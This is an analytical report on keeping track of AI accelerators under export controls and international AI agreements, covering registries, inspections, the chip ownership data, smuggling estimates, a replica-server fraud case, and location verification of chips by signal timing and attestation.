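Avellar and Grunewald propose random returns, which need no on-site inspector. The verifier picks serial numbers at random from its list, and the owner has to send those chips back at short notice. A substitute would have the wrong serial number, and the short deadline leaves little time to retrieve a chip from whoever bought it.

For 100,000 accelerators, the usual sample of 299 would require shipping about $9 million of hardware at 2025 prices. Removing an accelerator may also put the rest of its server temporarily out of use. Owners would accept this far less often than they would accept visits, so the method would work best as an occasional test.

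Random returns could continue after a new government stopped issuing visas, if the owner and the couriers were still working. Suppose 280 of the 299 chips arrive. In peacetime, the missing 19 would suggest that about 4,000 to 10,000 chips were missing from the whole stock. After a coup, some of the 19 may be behind a roadblock or in a building whose manager has fled. The verifier would know that the 280 still existed, but could conclude much less about the rest.

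*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at RAND, concentrates on how owners use their chips. It describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. In peacetime a cheat would have to get past several of these. In a collapse, however, the layers are less independent, because one power cut could disable the chips and the devices together, and the staff might leave on the same day.

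### American rules since November 2026

For a time, US regulations came close to requiring a chip inventory from one group of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a special approval for trusted data centres abroad. The bureau's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (January 2025) required approved companies to report their chips every 1 February and 1 August, facility by facility. The report had to cover chips lost, damaged, broken, moved or resold. Companies had to keep the records for five years, and the bureau could audit the records and the buildings.

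The requirement for a half-yearly count has probably ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 package that included the guidelines. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the interim rule also removes the data centre authorisation. The count was a condition of holding that authorisation. The practical loss may be small, because the bureau acknowledges that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

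The new duties mostly concern data centres' customers. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. An exporter who claims not to need a licence must find out whom the data centre serves and keep records of the centre's own checks on its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

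Some of the new paperwork concerns the chips themselves. Exporters need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter or other party making the transfer must report them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use, which would give Malaysia the start of its own registry.

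In January 2026, the Federal Register published licence conditions for certain chips sold to China. The conditions require the recipient to check its customers, and they cap shipments of each product at half the number sold to customers in the United States. Somebody has to keep a running total of shipments to apply the cap, and that total would survive a change of government in China.

None of these records is a current inventory. A data centre could lose 500 of its 5,000 accelerators and its customer records would stay the same, while shipment reports cover only the chips that arrive.

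The new rule also applies after export. If a data centre later begins to serve restricted customers on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company is foreign. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might therefore limit the rule. A foreign operator would also give an American licence low priority during a coup.

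The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would come closer to a registry. His original text would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before they are exported, and licence holders to tell the bureau if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. It would also allow the bureau to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. That record would be in Washington, out of reach of anyone who seized power in the importing country.

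The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who declares | Who keeps the record | How often it changes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry described by Convergence Analysis | Vendors, then owners | US export control bureau | At manufacture and at each transfer | The same bureau |
| US data centre approval, until November 2026 | Approved companies | US export control bureau | Twice a year | The same bureau |
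| Consolidation under Scher and colleagues | Owners and governments | International technical body | Continuously, while inspectors have access | International inspectors, with separate US and Chinese checks |
| Random returns | Owners, by sending chips | The verifier | At each request | The verifier, away from the site |

### 100,000 accelerators and no government

The following comparison is a thought experiment with invented figures. A state has declared 100,000 accelerators. Two commercial data centres have 20,000 each, 20 smaller ones have 2,000 each, and 200 universities, companies and public bodies have 100 each. The president then flees, the ministries close, and inspectors can't return for six months.

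The state might have used any of three designs. Under a national registry, one of its own ministries keeps the list and owners update it every six months. Under an international registry, an organisation abroad keeps the list and owners update it monthly. Under consolidation, the state has moved all its accelerators into two sites, each holding 50,000, and inspectors live nearby.

On the first day, the national list is three months old on average. If 1 per cent of chips move each month without a new entry, about 3,000 are no longer at their listed location. The international list has about 500 such errors. Neither figure is alarming. The greater danger is that an official could erase or rewrite the only complete copy of the national list in an afternoon.

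The organisation abroad should close the old list on that day and keep any later entries separate. Otherwise, a faction that had seized the passwords could record a transfer of thousands of chips to itself in what looked like an ordinary update.

The resident inspectors at the consolidated sites can make a final count. Each site has 6,250 servers if each server holds eight accelerators, and an electronic scan might take only a few hours if the power stays on. The inspectors could then send the results abroad, seal the doors and leave. They should expect to have to leave, as inspectors did in Iraq in 1998 and 2003 and in Syria in March 2026, but a commander who wanted hostages might stop them.

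Updates stop during the first month under all three designs. A registry that owners update only when they transfer a chip is especially weak here, because the list looks the same whether no chips have moved or nobody is reporting. If every owner confirmed its holdings each month, even when nothing had changed, the registry's staff could see which sites had stopped reporting and when.

The organisation abroad can still send the serial numbers to customs services, repair centres and dealers in neighbouring countries, and ask foreign companies with data centres in the state for whatever their head offices can see. UNMOVIC found only a few dozen rocket engines with a comparable list for Iraq, and accelerators are easier to hide. If the national registry's file has disappeared, the verifier must first reconstruct it from the manufacturers' sales records.

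The outcome at the consolidated sites depends mostly on the guards. If they stay at the gates, nearly all the accelerators may still be in their racks when the inspectors return. If they join a faction, that faction gains 50,000 accelerators with power, cooling and networking already in place. By the formula above, it could pass the 10^24 limit in under six hours. It would also need skilled staff and training data, but the hardware would cause little delay.

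Suppose the inspectors return after six months and 5 per cent of the dispersed chips have moved each month since the government fell. About 29,000 entries on the national list would be wrong, compared with 27,000 on the international one. Updating the list six times as often makes very little difference, because most of the errors arise after the collapse. Keeping a copy abroad would help far more than updating the list more often.

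If the inspectors sampled 299 accelerators at random from the dispersed stock, they would on average have to visit about 74 of the 222 sites. In Syria the OPCW visited a little more than 20 locations in its first 14 months or so, and at that pace 74 visits would take more than four years. The inspectors would probably give up strict randomness and start with the 22 largest sites, which had 80 per cent of the chips. That would be sensible, but they would learn nothing about the other 20,000 chips. If the stock had been consolidated at two sites, they could visit both in a few weeks.

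| | National registry | International registry | Two consolidated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of the list on the first day | 3 months | 2 weeks | Same day |
| Wrong locations on the first day | about 3,000 | about 500 | Few |
| Wrong locations after six months | about 29,000, if the list survives | about 27,000 | Few, or 50,000 and more if a site falls |
| Sites to visit for a sample of 299 | about 74 | about 74 | 2 |

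Consolidation also makes violations easier to identify after a government collapses. Under either registry, inspectors who find 200 accelerators in an unmonitored warehouse have to look up each chip's number to learn whether the owner had declared it there. They could skip that step under a rule that bans groups of more than 16 outside monitored sites, because the group would already violate the rule.

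None of the three designs would reveal how many chips the old government had kept off the list.

### What the texts provide for a political break

The removed US guidelines directly covered one kind of political break. Some approvals for companies outside a group of close allies depended on an arrangement between their government and the United States, and the bureau could revoke the companies' status if either government ended it. A new regime could thus have released its data centres from the half-yearly count by ending the arrangement, just when an outside record would have been most useful. A better clause would have required a final report before the status lapsed.

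The guidelines also required approved companies to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. A private operator can do little against an army, but these procedures could include taking a final electronic inventory and storing a copy of the records in another country.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve surprise inspections by consensus. If the two backed rival governments in a collapsed state, either could block an inspection there. The problem would be worse if either country's own government were disputed, since nobody could be sure who held that country's vote.

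The draft lets the director of the technical body immediately change the size of cluster that needs monitoring if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it. During a collapse, the director could lower the limit from 16 chips to eight, which would make more stolen clusters illegal. But this emergency power covers only technical limits and would not help an inspector cross a front line.

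Scher and colleagues give two examples of who might defeat their agreement: countries that stay outside it and member states with secret projects. A member state whose government has collapsed may fit neither. It is still a member, because the treaty binds the state, but there may be no one hiding anything on a government's behalf. Enforcement under the agreement begins with sanctions and diplomatic pressure, and there would be no government to pressure.

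### Fewer places to guard, more to lose at each

The best argument for consolidating the chips at fewer sites is that a verifier has limited staff and a collapse leaves it little time. A force of 444 guards could post two at each of the 222 dispersed sites or 222 at each of the two large ones. Inspectors could also recount the chips faster at two sites than at 222. In Iraq, looters stripped more than a hundred of the sites UNMOVIC had monitored, and no force in the country could have guarded them all.

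The best argument against is that one seizure takes far more. Suppose that each site, of whatever size, has a 10 per cent chance of falling to looters or a militia, independently of the others. The expected loss is the same under both arrangements, 10,000 accelerators, but the risk has a different shape:

| | Chance of losing at least half the stock | Chance of losing a cluster of 2,000 or more |
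|---|---|---|
| 222 dispersed sites | about 0.1% | 90% |
| Two sites of 50,000 | 19% | 19% |

Whether dispersing or consolidating the chips is worse depends on how many a dangerous training run needs. If 2,000 stolen accelerators are enough, as the thresholds in Scher et al. imply, a country with dispersed chips is almost certain to suffer a serious loss, and consolidation is much safer. If a dangerous run needs 50,000, consolidation is what makes the disaster possible. As training methods improve and fewer chips are needed for the same result, consolidation becomes relatively safer.

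The assumption of independence understates the chance of losing both large sites, because a general who takes the capital may command the guards at both. Sites in different regions, under different commanders, would come closer to being independent. Five sites of 20,000 chips each would cut the chance of losing at least half the stock to less than 1 per cent, but raise the chance of losing at least one site to 41 per cent. Inspectors could still visit all five within about four months, even at the pace of the work in Syria.

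A consolidated stock is also easier to attack. The notes on the treaty list this as an advantage because other members could more easily destroy the chips of a state that persistently broke the rules. After a collapse, a nervous neighbour could attack the stock without waiting for a decision, as Israel did when it bombed Syria's remaining chemical weapons. This would remove the threat from the accelerators, but inspectors would have to account for them from fragments.

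Scher and colleagues considered going further and decommissioning existing chips and chip factories. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, but with chips in place it could move quickly. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to deter a breach. That choice is harder to defend for a state whose government might collapse within a year. An agreement could let such states use data centres elsewhere remotely instead of keeping large stocks of chips at home.

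Cost is an objection to any proposal to register chips. Governments may have to build data centre space before they can move small clusters into it, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets. They think it is worth it because they expect the present race to end far worse. Readers who think superintelligence is much less dangerous will find that argument weak. A registry would be easier to justify under a modest agreement that only capped the growth of computing power.

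Many governments would also object to having foreign inspectors stationed permanently in their data centres, under a council on which they have no seat. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China have the most influence over AI, and that a small council can act faster. Other states could join it later. States that signed would gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would be denied the chips. These terms might persuade a government to sign, but its successor could see the agreement as imposed by two great powers on a discredited regime. A new government would have less reason to resent a national registry, but that is also the kind of registry it could most easily destroy.

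Confidentiality is a problem for all three designs. Inspectors with continuous access could learn a company's methods or a state's military uses of the chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information. They want engineers to develop tamper-resistant chip features that would reduce the need for inspections. The notes on the treaty estimate that good versions are two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two years if somebody is already tracking the chips. Until then, the choice is between on-site inspectors and a list of chip locations held abroad, which the state could seal cryptographically to keep the locations secret.

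## Data on who holds the chips and how many escape the records

A rough list of the world's accelerators already exists outside government. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many each large company owns and maps the biggest data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used its figures to judge how much of the stock a verifier could find. They count 20.2 million accelerators worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company and placed about 15 per cent in identified facilities.

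The 20.2 million seems to measure computing power, although Koopmanschap and Barten present it as a count of chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, reports 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of each model by that model's peak speed relative to an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold 10,000 H100s or about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so a declaration that gave only the total in H100-equivalents would not help an inspector count the chips in the racks.

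The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It apparently comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By 31 March 2026 Epoch AI had located 5.2 million, or 26 per cent of the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data centre map puts the share at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the increase is probably due to Epoch AI expanding its search.

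### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates who owns 15.7 million accelerators by dividing chip companies' reported revenue by estimated prices, then splitting the resulting number of chips among customers. Nobody has traced the chips themselves to their owners. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share.

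Microsoft is a typical case in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures. Analysts put it at 19 per cent of all Nvidia's revenue through 2024. Data centre products made up 88 per cent of that revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought nothing else, so its share of data centre sales was 19 / 0.88, or between 21 and 22 per cent. Large customers also get a discount, which means that their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the money. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, Epoch AI multiplies their chips by

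(1 − *h* × *d*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, this adds 3 to 6 per cent.

Some companies disclose enough data to check the result. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that in 2024 its fleet grew by 197,000 chips and its power capacity by 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI used this figure and later power disclosures to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, give or take a few per cent.

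Estimates like these contain no serial numbers. If Microsoft lost 5,000 accelerators, neither its share of Nvidia's revenue nor its entry in the table would change. The errors can also be much larger than any plausible theft. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the institute found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had added about a million nonexistent H100-equivalents, around 5 per cent of the world total.

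### Unknown owners and unknown locations

The public figures for chips sold through 2025 are as follows:

| | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold through 2025 | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Assigned to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Assigned to Chinese buyers as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In located facilities, March 2026 | 5.2 million | 26% |

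An owner that Epoch AI cannot name may be well known to its own government. The "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, as well as "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote but companies usually own. These projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, because a cluster would reach it only if one group owned all the missing chips and kept them together.

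Chips can lack a known location without having been hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so its map would miss an A100 in an older university machine room. Other chips may have been sold but not yet installed. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be used until months later.

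The owner of most chips is therefore known, but not the building that houses them. Epoch AI's ownership data do not cover which country a company keeps its chips in, and American cloud companies often build abroad. Knowing who owns a chip also does not identify who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A cloud company's records could show a verifier where the chips are, but would not by themselves show what its customers have been training on them.

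### Records outside the host state

If a government fell and its chip registry was destroyed, the manufacturers would still know roughly how many accelerators they had made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Each company counts its output for commercial reasons, so a verifier could compare their totals without the fallen government's help.

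Production totals cap the number of chips in the world, but a verifier also needs to know how many reached a given country. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips. A shipment normally leaves a record in both the exporting and importing countries, and a coup in the importing country would endanger only that country's record.

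Corporate ownership is another safeguard. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their head offices presumably hold asset lists for their foreign data centres. Some data centres are also collateral for loans, and a foreign lender might keep a list of what it could repossess.

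Owners' records are probably least protected from a change of regime in the countries where that protection is most needed. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* are all in the United States, and their owners' records are there too. In a less stable state, the chips are more likely to belong to a local cloud company or a national project, whose records may be within easy reach of a new government.

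China would also be a hard case because it makes some of its own accelerators. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad. It estimates that China had legally bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022, which leaves roughly 700,000 of the 1.12 million to other makers, including Huawei. After a change of regime in China, no foreign seller would have a record of the Huawei chips, and a verifier would be in the same position as the inspectors who could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops.

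Foreign sales records would matter more the longer inspectors were away. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a country's purchases followed this trend through an 18-month gap in inspections, it would end up with about four times the computing power it had at the baseline, three-quarters of it bought during the gap. Those purchases would be missing from the old declaration, but the sellers would have invoices for them.

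### Where the sales trail ends

The manufacturer's record is reliable up to the first buyer. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy from Nvidia or from server makers such as Dell, while others buy from resellers supplied by a few big distributors. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had reason to know that the reseller planned to divert the chips.

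Avellar and Grunewald conclude that nobody could follow the full paper trail of every chip, and they recommend using document checks mainly to confirm that American companies are not themselves selling to forbidden customers. To see a foreign reseller's books, American officials would usually need help from the reseller's government, which might no longer exist after a collapse.

Seizure is a different problem, because the foreign owner has excellent records but no access to the chips. If a militia took over an American company's data centre, the company could list the serial number of every chip there when the connection failed. It would then probably write the site off and claim on any insurance. The accelerators would disappear from the company's books while they were still running, much as if a manager had falsely recorded them as scrapped. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces had no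 separate entry for equipment behind a front line. A chip inventory with such an entry would keep the accelerators listed until somebody had seen them destroyed.

Public estimates tend to overstate how many working chips remain. Epoch AI's world total adds up sales, so it would generally still include accelerators that had failed or burned in a bombed data centre. A verifier who subtracted a country's surviving chips from its recorded purchases would have to account for all such losses before attributing any of the difference to theft.

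### Chips smuggled to China

The best evidence on how many accelerators escape the records comes from smuggling to China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

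For this estimate, Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted the total for false or exaggerated claims. It then allowed for undetected smuggling. It used a middle detection rate of 25 per cent, at which each known chip represents four smuggled chips, and a range from 10 per cent, at which each represents ten, to 80 per cent. It had no direct evidence for the detection rate and drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

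For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then scaled up the result to include chips that bypass dealers. The two methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

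Two earlier estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Period | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Their estimates and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from the same paper. The range in CNAS (2025) is so wide that smuggled chips could have supplied anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

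Two cases also account for most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known allegations. About 141,000 come from the Super Micro indictment and another 111,000 from press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference, which inspectors would also calculate in a recount, is about 50,000 chips. Nobody has proved where those chips are. They could be in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

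Most smuggled chips probably came from the "Other" category, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the sales credited to the largest American buyers were diverted. On that assumption, smuggling would account for about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the category, with a full range of a tenth to nearly half.

Smuggled chips are hidden from American regulators, but the Chinese authorities may know where they are, since selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. Under an international agreement, China could declare its smuggled accelerators along with the rest if declaring them carried no penalty. A verifier would then find more chips in the declaration than Nvidia's sales to China could account for, and this discrepancy would be welcome because it would come from China disclosing smuggled chips.

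Looted accelerators would find buyers, because a market for smuggled chips already exists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 Chinese distributors of restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, enough to fill about 25 to 40 servers. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price.

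### The replica servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun over the alleged dummy servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

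Prosecutors say there were thousands of replicas and allege that the group staged some of them for Super Micro's own auditors in August 2025. The group allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again for a US Department of Commerce inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates that inspection to December.

Part of this is no longer only an allegation, because Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. His plea does not establish the guilt of the others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

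If the allegations are true, the check failed because it was poorly done. If most of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, switching on three or four at random would almost certainly expose them. In *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee, Allen cited an earlier report of this kind, a December 2024 press investigation into smugglers who had deceived inspectors.

The allegations also show a limit of records held abroad. Super Micro would have known exactly which servers it had sold and to whom, but its files contained false statements about who was using them. A verifier relying on those files after a coup in the buyer's country would have had accurate serial numbers but would have looked for the servers in the wrong country.

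Records eventually exposed other suspected schemes. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) cites this case and one from August 2025, and notes that investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

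### When a data centre becomes hard to find

Chips missing from the records may still be found through the data centres that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers resemble those of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

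The threshold rests on very little data. Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres and published the results in 2025. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The four misses could also be chance, since a method that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

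More computing power will also fit under a threshold set in megawatts as chips improve. Judging by CoreWeave's fleet, 10 megawatts supports the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s. The newer Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws 824 megawatts and has just over a million H100-equivalents, or about 12,400 per 10 megawatts.

Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Electricity records would help if the power company shared them, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load all day. The number of places to check rises quickly as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

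Koopmanschap and Barten argue that in a stable country, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, because they would then track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. After a change of regime, one search would not be enough, because chips already inside the system can leave it. If a militia moved 2,000 H100s to a warehouse, the chips would draw no power until somebody plugged them in, and then about 2 megawatts, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

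The collapse would also remove some of the ways to find undeclared chips. Power records depend on a working utility, and survey flights need permission to enter the airspace. Satellites would still work, but they are best at finding large data centres, which were probably on the old declaration already.

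## Tests of locating, identifying and disabling equipment at a distance

A verifier abroad can check roughly where an accelerator is, provided that the chip is switched on and connected to a network. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

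greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A strict verifier would allow 1,500 kilometres, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass. The chip may be much closer, since routers and indirect cable routes add delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier can narrow the area by timing replies to several servers, drawing a circle of possible locations around each, and finding where the circles overlap.

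Timing a chip's responses to a server works best for ruling countries out. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. That may be all an export control agency needs to know. After a collapse, however, a militia might move accelerators only 10 kilometres, to a warehouse across a front line. This would change the round trip by about a tenth of a millisecond, and ordinary variations in network traffic would hide the difference.

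An owner can easily delay a chip's reply. O'Gara and colleagues think this matters little, because a verifier can assume the worst about any chip whose replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden location. That assumption would fail in a war. If a cut cable forced traffic onto a longer route and raised the reply time from 10 to 60 milliseconds, the verifier could only confirm that each honest owner's chips in the region were within 6,000 kilometres, rather than 1,000.

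Unusually fast connections are a greater problem. A verifier may assume typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate of a chip's distance, and a chip on a fast private link would then seem closer to the server than it is. An adversary could also interfere with the timing servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a particular site.

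### What engineers have built

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on H100 accelerators, but they do not give its accuracy. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, claims that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), but no published test supports that figure. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed the accuracy achievable in different parts of the world as an open question.

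The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure is about the price of 400 H100s. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

Nvidia's location verification technology is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring accelerators. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that its location estimates would be comparable to those of other internet services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Such services usually get the country right but can be wrong about the city.

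The owner installs a small program on each server. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it explained that the program reads data such as temperatures and errors, sends the data to Nvidia's cloud, and changes no settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also carries out attestation, in which the chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with its built-in key. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with expected values and return a pass or a fail, once a day or on demand. The service also monitors the older H100s and H200s, but without attestation.

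Passing the test shows that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The test does not identify who is using the chip, so the chips in a data centre that a militia had seized intact would still pass.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool then covered more than 100,000 accelerators and that Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites in person. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwell chips, they would be only a little over 1 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide through 2025.

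The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the neoclouds will have to supply location data for US government audits. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say exactly how the audits would check location. Nvidia had reportedly already made Fleet Intelligence a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user at that stage.

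Nvidia can impose such conditions because its partners want more chips. A new government that hoped to buy chips might also keep the software running, but looters who already had all the chips they wanted could delete it.

### Labels, keys and silicon

A timed reply is evidence of a chip's location only if it comes from the right chip. A serial number on a label is weak evidence of identity, as the alleged replica servers illustrate. Attestation, in which the chip signs a message with its own key, is stronger because a dummy has no key and another working chip of the same model has a different one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use labels as a quick screen, then confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and requesting a signature.

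A key is data, though, so anyone who copied it could have another machine reply in the chip's place. Extracting a key takes physical access and specialised equipment. A new regime that had seized thousands of accelerators would have the access and might have the equipment.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying individual chips by the tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model, which slightly affect the timing of their calculations. In the test, threads running on many processing units of one accelerator repeatedly race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it is the fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads race and how long each waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner cannot reuse an old reply.

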